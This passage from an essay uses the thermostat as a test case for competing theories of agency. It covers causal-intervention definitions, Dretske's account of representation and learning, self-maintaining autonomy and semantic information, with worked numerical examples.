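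Their main example is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. It moves in the direction it chooses 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9, and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of reaching the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. Now suppose the ice gets worse and the mouse slips 75% of the time. The two chances swap, and a mouse that knows about the ice will choose left, even though the cheese hasn't moved. The mouse can find this out by trying many times on the worse ice.

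Kenton and colleagues separate ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, from "mechanisms", such as the slipperiness of the ice and the mouse's rule for choosing. An experimenter changes one mechanism, holds all the others except the mouse's rule fixed, and checks whether that rule changes. The experimenter then cuts the mouse's choice off from its effects. If the mouse was adapting for the sake of those effects, it should stop adapting.

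This last check handles the worn switch correctly. A more powerful heater may make the switch go on and off more often and wear faster, so its rule does respond to a change in what it controls. But the switch would wear just as fast with the heater disconnected if something else warmed and cooled the room at the same pace, so the wear doesn't happen for the sake of anything.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies every decision and goal under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose the best rule available to them. The theorem therefore applies to systems made up of ideal decision-makers and ordinary physical processes. It is less helpful for borderline systems like thermostats, which Kenton and colleagues discuss informally.

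On this view, a thermostat is not an agent because it would not adapt if its heater were changed to cool the room. On a cold day, it would turn the heater on as usual and leave it on as the room got colder. An experimenter who warmed and chilled the sensor at random would find 1 bit of mutual information between the temperature and the switch both before and after the change. Mutual information measures how the switch responds to the room, but it doesn't show whether that response would change if the switch did something else, which is what this view requires of an agent.

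### Including the designers

If the designers had known that the device would cool the room, they would probably have made a different thermostat, such as one with the reversed switch from the first section, which works for a cooler but not for a heater. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They say the same about reinforcement learning, which trains an AI system by rewarding it. In their view, the trained system is usually not an agent because it follows a fixed rule, but the training process would have produced a different rule in a different environment.

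Both verdicts follow from the definition, because they concern different systems. But we learn more from the second about the designers than about the thermostat. A mason who cuts a stone to block a pipe would have cut a bigger one for a wider pipe, so the stone and the mason also pass the test together. The rock that fits by accident fails even if we include its history, because erosion would have shaped it the same way whatever the pipe's width. Including a thing's origins therefore helps distinguish design from accident, but it doesn't distinguish an agent from a tool.

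The way the procedure labels variables adds to this problem. If a model leaves out a real decision but includes its direct effects, the procedure labels those effects as decisions. So if a model omits the designers' choice but still makes the switch's design depend on what the heater does, the procedure can attribute the designers' decision to the thermostat.

Kenton and colleagues include the creation process because they want to detect goal-directed behaviour, and simple systems get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. This is a good reason to study a thermostat's origins, but it doesn't show that the thermostat itself acts.

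In a long comment on the team's online summary, also called *Discovering Agents*, a reader objects that most people think of agents as physical systems and would find it strange to count a system and the process that created it as one agent. The reader also argues that there is no clear boundary between ordinary variables and mechanisms. For instance, people can change their whole approach after a single event, which makes it hard to separate a rule from the experiences it governs. Much the same difficulty arises in deciding whether the learning thermostat has a new rule or only a new number in its memory.

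If a chemical that attracts *E. coli* became poisonous, an individual cell would presumably keep swimming towards it, but over many generations natural selection would favour cells that swam away. Like the thermostat, the bacterium would fail the test alone and pass it together with the process that created it. Someone who thinks bacteria are agents and thermostats are not will need another way to tell them apart.

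### Learning what the heater does

The thermostat that learns set-points makes the room colder when its heater becomes a cooler. The owner wakes up shivering and turns up the dial. The thermostat learns a higher set-point and runs the cooler for longer, so the owner turns the dial up further. The thermostat's rule changes, but not because of what the cooler does to the room. If the cooler were disconnected and the room were cold for some other reason, the owner would still turn up the dial and the thermostat would still learn the higher set-point. The thermostat therefore fails the check that cuts a choice off from its effects.

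Suppose a better-designed thermostat turns its device on and off at random for a few hours each week, records whether the room tends to get warmer or colder when the device is on, and sets its switch accordingly. If the heater became a cooler, this thermostat would reverse its switch within a week. If the device stopped affecting the room, enough random trials would show no difference between on and off, so there would be no basis for changing the switch. This thermostat seems to qualify as an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition without any help from its designers.

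With a working heater, this thermostat would behave just like an ordinary one for most of the week and have the same mutual information with the room. But it would act differently if its actions had other effects, which makes it look a little more as if it were trying to keep the room warm. Still, the extra program could be very short. Someone who is sure that no household thermostat is an agent will think the definition is too broad, while someone who only doubted the basic model may accept this one as an agent. Under Kagan and colleagues' account, this thermostat is in Class III if the setting of the switch is part of its rule, and in Class II if the setting is part of its memory.

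### Judging what matters

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* also asks for more than a fixed reaction, but it doesn't strictly require a change of rule. It is a theory of AI assistants that must decide for themselves when to act, ask, wait or keep quiet. To be an agent, a system needs all of the following, at least in part:

- Standing intent, or lasting commitments
- Perception of its situation
- Appraisal of significance, or weighing how much something matters
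- Selection of behaviour within limits
- Feedback that leads it to revise its behaviour

A basic thermostat follows a fixed rule, so no outcome changes how it behaves next time. The partial credit it gets for feedback is enough to keep this from disqualifying it as an agent, but it fails on appraisal.

Appraisal must meet two conditions. The system has to interpret its current input using something it stores or predicts, such as a memory of earlier events or the likely consequences of acting. It also has to weigh how much the situation matters rather than just apply a fixed test. The paper describes a program that passes on a message because the sender is important and the calendar shows a meeting. The program uses stored knowledge, but it only checks whether a condition is true. A basic thermostat meets neither condition. It stores a set-point, but the paper doesn't count that as enough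 to interpret the temperature reading.

A more elaborate thermostat might meet both. Suppose it has learned that somebody is home 10% of the time at two in the afternoon and 95% of the time at seven in the evening. The set-point is 20°C and the room is at 17°C. The thermostat multiplies the 3-degree shortfall by the chance that somebody is home, which gives 0.3 in the afternoon and 2.85 in the evening, and heats the room in proportion. The same temperature matters more in the evening because of what the thermostat has learned about the household. This looks like at least a partial appraisal of significance, and the thermostat revises its estimates as people's habits change. If it also satisfies the other elements, the theory would count it as a delegated agent, one that acts under an authority somebody else can withdraw.

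The paper reports no experiments, so its conclusion about the basic thermostat depends on its definitions. Requiring appraisal makes sense for an assistant that has to know when to interrupt someone, but anyone who thinks agency is simply the pursuit of a goal has little reason to accept the requirement. Systems that count as agents can also differ very little from those that don't. The paper scores systems on nine elements that all forms of agency share, with half marks for partial ones. A basic thermostat gets 22%, a chatbot with no lasting memory gets 33%, and a chat assistant with memory and tools gets 39%. The assistant scores only half a mark more than the chatbot, for appraisal, but it counts as an agent and the chatbot does not.

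## The view that an agent must represent its situation and be able to get it wrong

A thermostat that has learned its household's habits will keep heating the house in the evening while everyone is away on holiday. We might say that it wrongly expected somebody to be home. Some philosophers think agency requires the capacity for this kind of error. In their view, an agent acts on how it takes things to be, which may differ from how things are. To do this, it needs internal states with intentionality, which means that they are about something and can therefore be false.

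A system can have positive mutual information between its input and output without having states that represent its situation and can get it wrong. The philosopher Fred Dretske developed an influential account of what else such states require, starting from the mathematical theory of information and ending with a theory of agency.

### Indication and error

Dretske's basic relation is indication. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, he holds that an event indicates that something is the case if, given the event and certain background conditions, the probability that it is the case is one. Where only visitors press doorbells, a ringing doorbell indicates that somebody is at the door. If people started making doorbells out of nuts, squirrels would press them too, and the ringing would no longer indicate a visitor.

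An indication can't be false. If a squirrel rings the doorbell, the ringing doesn't indicate a visitor, so it can't indicate one wrongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* makes the same point about measles. Colleen's spots mean measles only if she has measles, but the sentence "Colleen has measles" keeps its meaning when she is healthy. Beliefs are like the sentence in this way. Someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street may believe it is a cat, and the belief is about a cat even though no cat is there.

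If a switch's output only has to correlate with its input, rather than match it with certainty, the two can sometimes mismatch, but this doesn't make any mismatch a mistake. Mutual information stays the same if we swap the switch's outputs, so it can't show whether the common pairings or the rare ones are errors.

### A lamp beside the thermostat

Suppose a room is at 17°C and its thermostat is set to 20°C, but a lamp next to the thermostat keeps the air around the sensor at 22°C. The heater stays off and the people in the room get cold. We could say that the sensor misrepresents the room as warm, or that it correctly registers the warm air around it.

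A numerical example helps show why correlation can't settle this. Suppose the room is cold half the time and the lamp is on a fifth of the time, whatever the room's temperature. The lamp always makes the air at the sensor warm, and the sensor always reads that air correctly. The heater is then off 60% of the time. The table compares three things that the "heater off" state might be about.

| Possible content of "heater off" | Mutual information with the heater's state | How often it is true when the heater is off | Is the lamp case an error? |
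|---|---|---|---|
| The room is warm | 0.610 bits | 83% | Yes |
| The air at the sensor is warm | 0.971 bits | 100% | No |
| The room is warm or the lamp is on | 0.971 bits | 100% | No |

On Dretske's strict definition, the heater's being off doesn't indicate a warm room in this house, because the definition requires certainty and the probability is only 83%. It would indicate one only if there were no lamp near the thermostat. On a looser rule, a state is about whatever it carries most information about, which here is the air rather than the room. By the data-processing inequality, this rule never selects a distant cause over a nearer link in the same chain. Cases of error are then very hard to find, because the sensor usually registers the nearest link correctly even when something has gone wrong further away.

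The last row illustrates the disjunction problem, which Jerry Fodor made well known in 1984. If a fox in poor light makes someone think of a dog, we want to say that the person has mistaken a fox for a dog. But both dogs and foxes have caused the thought, so a theory that bases meaning on causes or correlations needs some reason to deny that the thought means "dog or fox", which would make it true.

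Most people would still call the lamp case an error, because the thermostat is for controlling the room's temperature. That standard comes from the people who make and use the thermostat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the height of a column of mercury depends on both temperature and air pressure, so the same tube can serve as a thermometer or a pressure gauge. Someone who kept the room permanently cold could use the thermostat to detect whether the lamp was on. The same state would then be correct, although nothing inside the thermostat had changed.

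### Dretske's account of agency

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske looks for a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on anybody's purposes. He uses the notion of function, because a thing can have a function without performing it. A diseased heart, for example, still has the function of pumping blood. Similarly, a state might have the function of indicating that a room is warm and fail to perform it when a lamp warms the sensor. For Dretske, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, and it gets this function when a system recruits it to cause some movement because of what it indicates.

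*Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig, 1993) uses a thermostat to distinguish triggering causes from structuring causes. When the temperature falls below 68°F, the thermostat turns on the heater. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause, but it doesn't explain why the thermostat turns on the heater and not the washing machine. That happens because someone connected the thermostat to the heater, which is the structuring cause. Dretske holds that when we explain what people do by citing their reasons, we are giving a structuring cause, because we are saying why an internal state leads to one movement and not another.

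In an agent, the structuring cause must be the agent's own learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out Dretske's requirements for an output to be an action:

1. Some internal state of the system correlates with a feature of its environment.
2. The system learns to produce the output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state correlates with that feature.

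Butlin's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. While exploring, the bird pecks at some pellets and finds them good to eat, and a connection forms between the visual state and pecking. The connection forms because the state is correlated with red pellets. If the state had occurred at random, pecking in response to it would have brought no particular reward. The state now represents red pellets, and Dretske is willing to call it a belief. If a red button later triggers the state and the bird pecks at it, the belief is false.

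According to Ludwig, Dretske identifies a basic desire for something with the tendency to form such connections when a movement brings that thing about. The bird's desire for food is its tendency to repeat, in the same circumstances, the movements that got it food.

### Why the thermostat and the plant fail

A basic thermostat meets only the first condition. Its metal strip bends in the cold, which turns on the heater, but the thermostat never learned to do this. The designers chose the strip because they knew how it responds to temperature, so what the strip indicates helps explain the wiring only through what they knew.

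Dretske's *Machines, Plants and Animals* (1999) discusses the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Something in the plant must correlate with the season and cause the change. Botanists say that the plant changes colour "in order to" attract pollinators. Dretske, as quoted in Bauer's *Normativity without Artifice* (2007), rejects this description because the plant would change colour whether or not the change attracted pollinators. In his view, it isn't enough for an agent to think and do things, since "the thinking must explain the doing".

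Dennett objected that Dretske gives no clear reason why learning should have this special role. Natural selection favoured ancestors of the scarlet gilia whose internal states tracked the season, so what those states indicated helps to explain why today's plants have them. Butlin considers the reply that plants and simple artefacts would otherwise count as agents, and admits that it is unsatisfying. Only someone who already doubts that thermostats are agents would have reason to accept the requirement on this basis. Butlin adds that agents may need some independence from the information that went into their initial form. This is a better reason, and it explains why the designers' knowledge doesn't help to make the thermostat an agent.

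Another of Dennett's examples shows a drawback of this requirement. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest. It hasn't learned to do this, so Dretske must deny that it acts on a belief about the eggs. He accepted this and told Dennett that he didn't think there were any innate beliefs.

### A thermostat that meets Dretske's conditions

The basic thermostat fails, but a slightly better one may pass. Suppose a thermostat has two temperature sensors, one in the living room and one on an outside wall. For the first few weeks, each sensor controls the heater in turn. The thermostat then keeps the sensor under which the owner adjusted the dial less often. This is the indoor sensor, because its state correlates with the temperature of the room. The thermostat has therefore learned to turn on the heater when that sensor is cold, partly because of this correlation. If a lamp later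 warms the sensor, Dretske's theory seems to imply that the thermostat misrepresents the room, whatever its designers intended.

This verdict runs into a difficulty that Dretske himself raised about bacteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes ocean bacteria that can't live where there is much oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field and steer them down towards sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their death. We could describe the magnets' function as indicating sediment with little oxygen, in which case this is an error, or as indicating the direction of the local magnetic field, in which case they performed it perfectly. Similarly, the two-sensor thermostat recruited a state that indicated both the temperature of the room and the temperature of the air at the sensor.

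Dretske's 1986 solution requires that the creature be able to learn any number of new ways of detecting the same thing. If it can, no fixed list of nearby signals covers everything the state responds to, and the distant thing is what the signals have in common. A thermostat with one working sensor fails this test, while Dennett's enriched thermostat, which can see people shiver and hear them complain, might pass. The test also implies that a creature that can't learn can't be in error, even in what its senses deliver from birth. By 1988 Dretske had dropped the test as a condition on having content, and required learning only for content that explains behaviour. That leaves the lamp case without a clear answer for simple systems.

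Fodor doubted that there is a principled line between learning and having learned. Suppose the lamp was on during the last evening of the thermostat's trial period. The indoor sensor could still have been selected, so the thermostat might equally well have learned to respond to "the room is warm or the lamp is on". In a classroom, we could appeal to what the teacher meant the pupil to learn, but that would bring back the purposes that Dretske wanted to do without.

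Ludwig objects on different grounds. A state acquires the function of indicating something only once it already causes the movement, so having that function can't explain why it causes the movement. It does so because it indicated something earlier, during learning. One could reply that mentioning the function directs us to those earlier facts, but Ludwig asks why we shouldn't just cite the facts. This is a serious problem for Dretske's claim that the content of our beliefs explains our behaviour, but less of a problem for the narrower idea that a history of learning separates agents from other things.

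### Learning without a goal

Butlin accepts the learning requirement but thinks Dretske's conditions count too many systems as agents. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. For each training picture, the network assigned a probability to each category, and the training procedure then used the correct label to adjust the network's internal connections. Eventually some pattern of activity inside it correlated with pictures of pandas and caused the output "panda", and training preserved this causal link because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, yet it doesn't seem to pursue anything. It performs a function, but so does a heart, which isn't an agent.

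Butlin's remedy is to require that the learning be sensitive to what outputs lead to. AlexNet's outputs had no effect on which picture came next, and its training compared each output only with the right answer for that picture. By contrast, when a system is trained by reinforcement learning to play Atari games, its moves change what appears on the screen, and a move that scores nothing may be the only way to reach a place where it can score highly. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of the total reward that will follow from each action in each situation. After every action, it compares the old estimate with the reward just received plus the estimated value of the best next action. Over many games, a high score thus raises the estimates for the earlier moves that made it possible, and the system comes to choose those moves because of what they lead to.

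Butlin thinks that such a system remains an agent after its developers stop training it, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. This contradicts the view that an agent must still be able to change its responses. If a second network learned to copy the first one's every move from a table of correct answers, Butlin would deny that it was an agent. On this view, two systems could have the same wiring and carry the same information from input to output, but only one would be an agent.

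The basic thermostat fails Butlin's test because it never learned anything. The two-sensor thermostat seems to pass, since it scored each arrangement by how often the owner turned the dial over the following days, which depended on how the heater had affected the room. Anyone certain that no thermostat could be an agent will need to require more for agency than representation and learning.

### A being with no history

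If representation depends on history, a being with no history represents nothing. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes the standard thought experiment, in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of the philosopher Donald Davidson. Swampman behaves exactly as Davidson would. But no evolution or learning produced his brain, so theories like Dretske's imply that he has no beliefs, and therefore that he isn't acting when he appears to order a coffee because he wants one. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey in which the author's colleagues gave this as their main reason for not accepting such theories.

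Ludwig makes a similar point without the lightning example. If you became convinced that someone, perhaps you, had existed for only five minutes, you would still explain their behaviour by citing reasons. When we ask why someone opened a window, we don't seem to be asking about their distant past.

Butlin replies by accepting that Swampman would not immediately be an agent. Some properties depend on history. A burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, however closely it resembles one. Swampman would also begin to learn as soon as he started to interact with the world, so he wouldn't have to wait long to become one. Butlin adds that theories based only on what happens at the moment of action have trouble distinguishing AlexNet from the game-playing system, because neither does much reasoning before it produces an output.

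The reply works better for representation than for agency. It is fairly easy to believe that Swampman's thought "Paris" isn't about Paris, since he has never had any contact with the city, but harder to believe that he isn't acting when he ducks to avoid a branch. A thermostat assembled by lightning, however, would have no designers and no history of learning, so there would be no reason to call its response to the lamp a mistake, and few people would feel that the theory had overlooked something.

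### Intrinsic and derived intentionality

Searle distinguishes derived intentionality, like that of a fuel gauge, from intrinsic intentionality, which a state has whether or not anyone interprets it. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, illustrates the contrast with a person who thinks there is a dog in the yard and a thermometer that shows 22°C. The person is mistaken if there is no dog, but if the temperature isn't 22°C, the thermometer is "not mistaken but malfunctioning".

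The lamp complicates this a little, because the thermostat beside it isn't malfunctioning either. Every part works as its makers intended, and only the people who put the lamp there have made a mistake. But this fits Searle's distinction well, because it suggests that our own purposes are the only ones we can find to judge the thermostat by.

Dennett denies that our own intentionality differs in kind from a machine's. He imagines an American vending machine that detects quarters. In the United States, it makes an error if it accepts a Panamanian quarter-balboa, a coin of the same size, weight and metal. If someone ships the machine to Panama to sell drinks, accepting the balboa becomes correct and accepting a quarter becomes the error. The mechanism is the same in both countries. Searle and Dretske could agree that the machine's states mean whatever its users need them to mean.

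Dennett then supposes that someone wants to sleep until the year 2401 and builds a robot to protect their body until then. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger, form plans and bargain with other robots without supervision. If artefacts can have only derived intentionality, then the robot's intentionality derives from the sleeper's purposes. But evolution built us in much the same way, as machines that preserve our genes, so Dennett argues that our intentionality would then derive from the "purposes" of our genes.

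Dennett acknowledges an obvious weakness in the comparison, which is that the sleeper has real purposes, while genes have none and can't interpret anything. If our thoughts get their meaning from natural selection, that looks more like the origin of intentionality than a case of borrowing it. Still, the robot shows that being made by someone for a purpose is a poor reason to deny that something has thoughts of its own. Dretske partly agreed, telling Dennett that an artefact could acquire original intentionality through learning but couldn't have it when it was first created.

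Keshet uses the distinction to argue that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are not morally responsible for what they produce. Keshet holds that responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments, and that such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard its actions as its own. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, then samples from these probabilities. Keshet argues that this randomness isn't choice, since it makes the output vary without making the model its author. The thermostat with the corroded contact supports that part of the argument, since it qualified as an agent under the two-way information proposal because its contact was unreliable.

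The claim that these models lack intrinsic intentionality is more open to dispute. Keshet's evidence is that developers train them to predict text, with an objective that doesn't refer to meaning or truth. But the bird's reward didn't refer to redness either. Dretske's theory requires internal states that came to control outputs because of what they correlate with, and learning to predict text could produce such states. Butlin agrees with Keshet that a model trained only to predict the next word isn't an agent, but Butlin's reason is easier to check, since it is that the model's outputs don't affect its later inputs during training. Developers also fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning, which could matter on Butlin's account if it rewards outputs for their consequences. Keshet's standard is also much higher than the one at issue for thermostats, because it requires the ability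 to make commitments, which bacteria and most animals lack.

### Reading a model into a thermostat

A mathematical result seems to imply that a thermostat represents its situation. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". Their theorem was narrower than the title, since it covered only regulators that are not needlessly complex. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a broader result using a different notion of a model. They show that whenever a system succeeds at regulating something, an observer can interpret the system as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to its sensors.

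The proof treats the regulator and its environment as two coupled machines that change state step by step. An observer picks a "good set" of combined states, for example all those in which the room is between 19 and 25°C. The system is a good regulator if the good set contains a group of states that the two machines never leave once they are in it. Virgo and colleagues call this group a regulating set.

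Suppose a room warms by one degree per step while the heater is on and cools by one degree per step while it is off. The thermostat turns the heater on when the room falls to 20°C and off when it reaches 24°C, so the temperature keeps moving up and down between the two. At the start of any step, the room is at 20, 21, 22 or 23°C if the heater is on, and at 21, 22, 23 or 24°C if it is off. An observer can therefore treat "on" as the belief that the room is between 20 and 23°C, and "off" as the belief that it is between 21 and 24°C. Each belief is true whenever the thermostat holds it, and the thermostat switches from one to the other when its sensor detects that the room has reached 20 or 24°C.

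The interpretation allows for error. If a lamp keeps the sensor at 24°C while the room cools to 15°C, the heater stays off and the corresponding belief about the room is false. But an observer who took the environment to be the air at the sensor would attribute a true belief instead. Virgo and colleagues say explicitly that the norms and beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the system, and that a different observer might attribute different ones. The theorem doesn't solve the problem of the lamp, because it applies only after the observer has decided what the thermostat is regulating.

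The theorem also permits trivial models, which is how Virgo and colleagues account for robots that perform tasks without any apparent model. Suppose a museum keeps its galleries between 19 and 25°C. If we treat a rock in one gallery as a regulator with a single state, and that temperature range as the good set, the rock is a good regulator because the rock and gallery together never leave the good set. The rock can be interpreted as having one unchanging belief, that the gallery is between 19 and 25°C. A disconnected heater in the gallery also qualifies, even though its output has no mutual information with anything, so having a model in this sense doesn't require responsiveness.

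The thermostat does better than the rock because it has two different beliefs and switches between them at the right times. Virgo and colleagues maintain that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of a system, even though the observer chooses whether to use them. But Dretske wanted beliefs to explain why a system came to behave as it does, and these beliefs can't do that because the observer works them out from how the thermostat and the room behave together. This is better evidence that "model" can be a weak notion than that a thermostat has thoughts about the room.

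*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* uses a much stronger notion of agency. Its agents must build a model of the world, use it to predict the results of different actions, and reliably perform the action with the best expected result. Suppose someone is deciding whether to walk to work when there is an 80% chance of rain. Exercise is worth 5 points to them and getting wet is worth −10, so walking scores −5 if it rains and 5 if it doesn't. The expected value of walking is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3, so they should take the bus if it scores higher. To do this, they must represent two futures, at least one of which will never happen. The thermostat's two "beliefs" concern only the present temperature, and it never compares the results of turning the heater on and leaving it off.

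### Agency without representation

This matters to the thermostat's status only if agents need intentionality. Tyler Burge argues in *Primitive Agency and Natural Norms* (2009) that they don't. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, swims by beating the tiny hairs on its surface in a coordinated way. Burge counts this as primitive action because the whole organism does it using its own capacities for behaviour, and he doesn't think the paramecium has to represent anything to do it. A heartbeat doesn't qualify, since it is the activity of one organ.

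Burge sets a high standard for representation. Sims reports in *A Continuum of Intentionality* that, for Burge, a perceptual state must be accurate or inaccurate, and accuracy is not the same as helping the organism survive. Burge suggests that perception in this sense may extend as far as spiders and their relatives. His standard for agency is low, so many creatures meet it without meeting the one for representation. In *Biological Agency*, Brizio and Tirassa (2016) also describe forms of agency in species without intentionality, though they reject the idea that every control system is a mind.

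Sims would instead lower the standard for intentionality. He proposes a continuum from human thought about absent things down to "weak" intentionality, in which processes inside an organism anticipate conditions it will need to seek or avoid. On this proposal, even bacteria may have states that are about something, whereas Burge would say they act without such states. Someone who thinks bacteria are agents can accept either position, but can't then exclude the thermostat simply because it has no beliefs.

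Neither position makes the thermostat an agent, because both are about living things. For Burge, primitive action is something a whole organism does. For Sims, weak intentionality concerns the conditions an organism must stay within to preserve its own organisation. The thermostat's set-point isn't such a condition, since the thermostat would work just as well if the room stayed at 10°C.

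## The view that an agent must act for its own continued existence

Some theorists of biology and cognition hold that an agent acts to keep itself going, so it succeeds or fails by its own standard rather than its makers' or users'. They think bacteria are agents and thermostats aren't, because a bacterium that stops finding food dies, while a thermostat that stops heating a room is unharmed. A system can pass any number of bits from input to output without having such a standard.

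### Three conditions

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde object that definitions like Russell and Norvig's rely on words such as "perceiving" and "acting" without explaining them. They look for conditions that don't take agency for granted and propose three, which they consider necessary and jointly sufficient for minimal agency.

The individuality condition requires a system to mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If an agent's boundary depended on an observer in the same way, something would have to settle the observer's boundary too, and so on without end. A cell avoids this regress because its chemical reactions build the membrane that holds them together.

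Interactional asymmetry means that the system must be an active source of what happens between it and its environment. Energy is a poor measure of this, since a gliding bird steers while the wind does most of the work. Mutual information and other statistical measures also have trouble. For most of the way down, someone who dives off a cliff moves much like someone who falls off it, but only the diver is acting. Barandiaran and colleagues propose instead that an agent changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other:

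dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S)

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. The agent can alter some of these conditions, p, during a period T. For example, a diver who pushes off from a rock goes from standing on solid ground to falling freely.

Finally, normativity requires the system to regulate its interactions by a norm of its own. The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from a person's own body, but they aren't actions because they aren't regulated by any goal.

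Barandiaran and colleagues discuss the first five cases in this table. The last row applies their conditions to a basic thermostat.

| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell taking in water by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if this benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
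| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Basic thermostat | No | Arguable | No | No |

The thermostat isn't an individual in this sense because its parts don't maintain each other. Its metal strip would bend just as well on a workbench. Whether the heater and the wiring belong to the thermostat depends on who is describing it.

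Asymmetry is harder to judge. The thermostat changes how the heater and the room interact by closing its switch, which resembles what the diver does. But Barandiaran and colleagues don't count a system as the source of its activity if a local mechanism drives it, and a single strip drives the switch. They also admit that a modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a condition or an ordinary variable, and whether the heater is on could be either.

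The thermostat clearly fails on normativity. Its owner chooses the set-point, and missing it has no consequences for the thermostat. The people in a heated house are in the kitten's position, since they need the warmth but something else provides it.

The bacterium meets all three conditions. It builds and repairs its own membrane, powers its own swimming, and needs the food it swims towards in order to keep doing both. It doesn't have to learn anything or change its rule to meet them, so this view can separate an individual bacterium from a thermostat, which the tests of adaptation could not do.

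### Information that keeps a system going

The scrambling test from *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, by Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert, turns a similar idea into a measurement. Information counts as meaningful, or "semantic", only if it affects the system's survival. For information that a system already has at the start, the calculation goes as follows:

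1. Divide the world into a system and its environment, and choose a period of time. Specify the probability p(x,y) that the system starts in state x and the environment in state y.
2. Choose a viability function, V, which measures how far the system still exists at the end of the period.
3. Let the system and environment run normally, and record V.
4. Start again with p(x)p(y) in place of p(x,y). Every state is as common as before, but the pairings are random, so the mutual information is zero. The amount by which V drops is the value of the information.
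5. Try partial scrambles, which prevent the system from distinguishing certain states of the environment. Of those that leave V unchanged, find the one that preserves the least mutual information. The amount it preserves is the semantic information.

The last step is necessary because a system may have a lot of information that it doesn't need. In one of Kolchinsky and Wolpert's simulations, food is equally likely to be in any of five places in a row. An agent starts in the middle and knows where the food is, so it has log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of information. It can eat food one place away, so it doesn't need to distinguish the middle three places. Merging them leaves three possibilities with probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, or 1.37 bits. If any more places were merged, the agent would sometimes starve, so 1.37 of its 2.32 bits are meaningful.

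The same method gives sensible results for very different things. If we swapped rocks between fields, they would last about as long as before. A hurricane would also last the next hour if we moved it to a different stretch of equally warm sea. But birds that had hidden food for the winter would be less likely to survive if we moved them to other forests, because their memories would no longer match the hiding places.

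Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a large amount of semantic information. That amount can't exceed the mutual information between the system and its environment, so some mutual information is necessary for agency but not sufficient.

### One bit each

A cell is in a drop of water with food on its left or its right, with equal probability. It starts in a state that matches the correct side and swims that way. If it swam the wrong way, it would starve before it could turn back. A thermostat is in a room that is equally likely to be cold or warm. Its switch starts closed if the room is cold and open if the room is warm. Each system has 1 bit of mutual information with its surroundings. Let V be the probability that the system is still in working order at the end of the day.

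We scramble the cell's information by assigning cells to drops at random. Half of them now swim away from the food, so the survival rate falls from 100% to 50%. The environment has only two states, so a scramble must either preserve the whole bit or destroy it. Destroying it lowers V, so the cell has 1 bit of semantic information.

If we assign thermostats to rooms at random, half the cold rooms start with the heater off and half the warm rooms start with it on. The occupants are uncomfortable for a while, but every thermostat still works when the day ends, so the thermostat has 0 bits of semantic information.

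This result depends on the choice of viability function. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mainly use negative entropy, so a system counts as more viable when its state is less uncertain. They reason that only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a bacterium's atoms would make a living bacterium, so a system whose state is very uncertain is unlikely to be alive.

But a thermostat's state includes the temperature of its sensor. Suppose a working thermostat keeps its sensor at one of 4 equally likely temperatures, an entropy of 2 bits. If we scrambled its readings all winter, the room's temperature would drift and the sensor might be at any of 16 equally likely temperatures, an entropy of 4 bits. Viability would fall by 2 bits although the thermostat was undamaged, so even an ordinary thermostat would have some semantic information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that low entropy isn't the same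 as keeping one's identity, since a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy. The probability of survival is a better measure here, but someone has to decide what counts as surviving.

Their theory also allows for error, because information can have negative value. A bacterium that sensed food and swam away from it would live longer if its information were scrambled. The theory can likewise treat the ocean bacteria that follow a bar magnet to their deaths as mistaken, without appealing to their history. The lamp beside an ordinary thermostat causes no such error, because it doesn't affect whether the thermostat survives.

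### A thermostat that heats its own battery

Imagine a cabin where the thermostat runs on a battery in the room it heats. If the room freezes, the battery fails permanently and the thermostat stops working. Half of all nights are cold enough to freeze an unheated room, and the thermostat runs the heater on exactly those nights.

If we scramble its information, the heater comes on half the time regardless of the weather. A freezing night then coincides with an unheated room a quarter of the time, so the thermostat has a 75% chance of surviving each night, and about a 6% chance of surviving ten. (A heater that was stuck on would also protect the battery, but the calculation concerns what this thermostat's own information does for it.)

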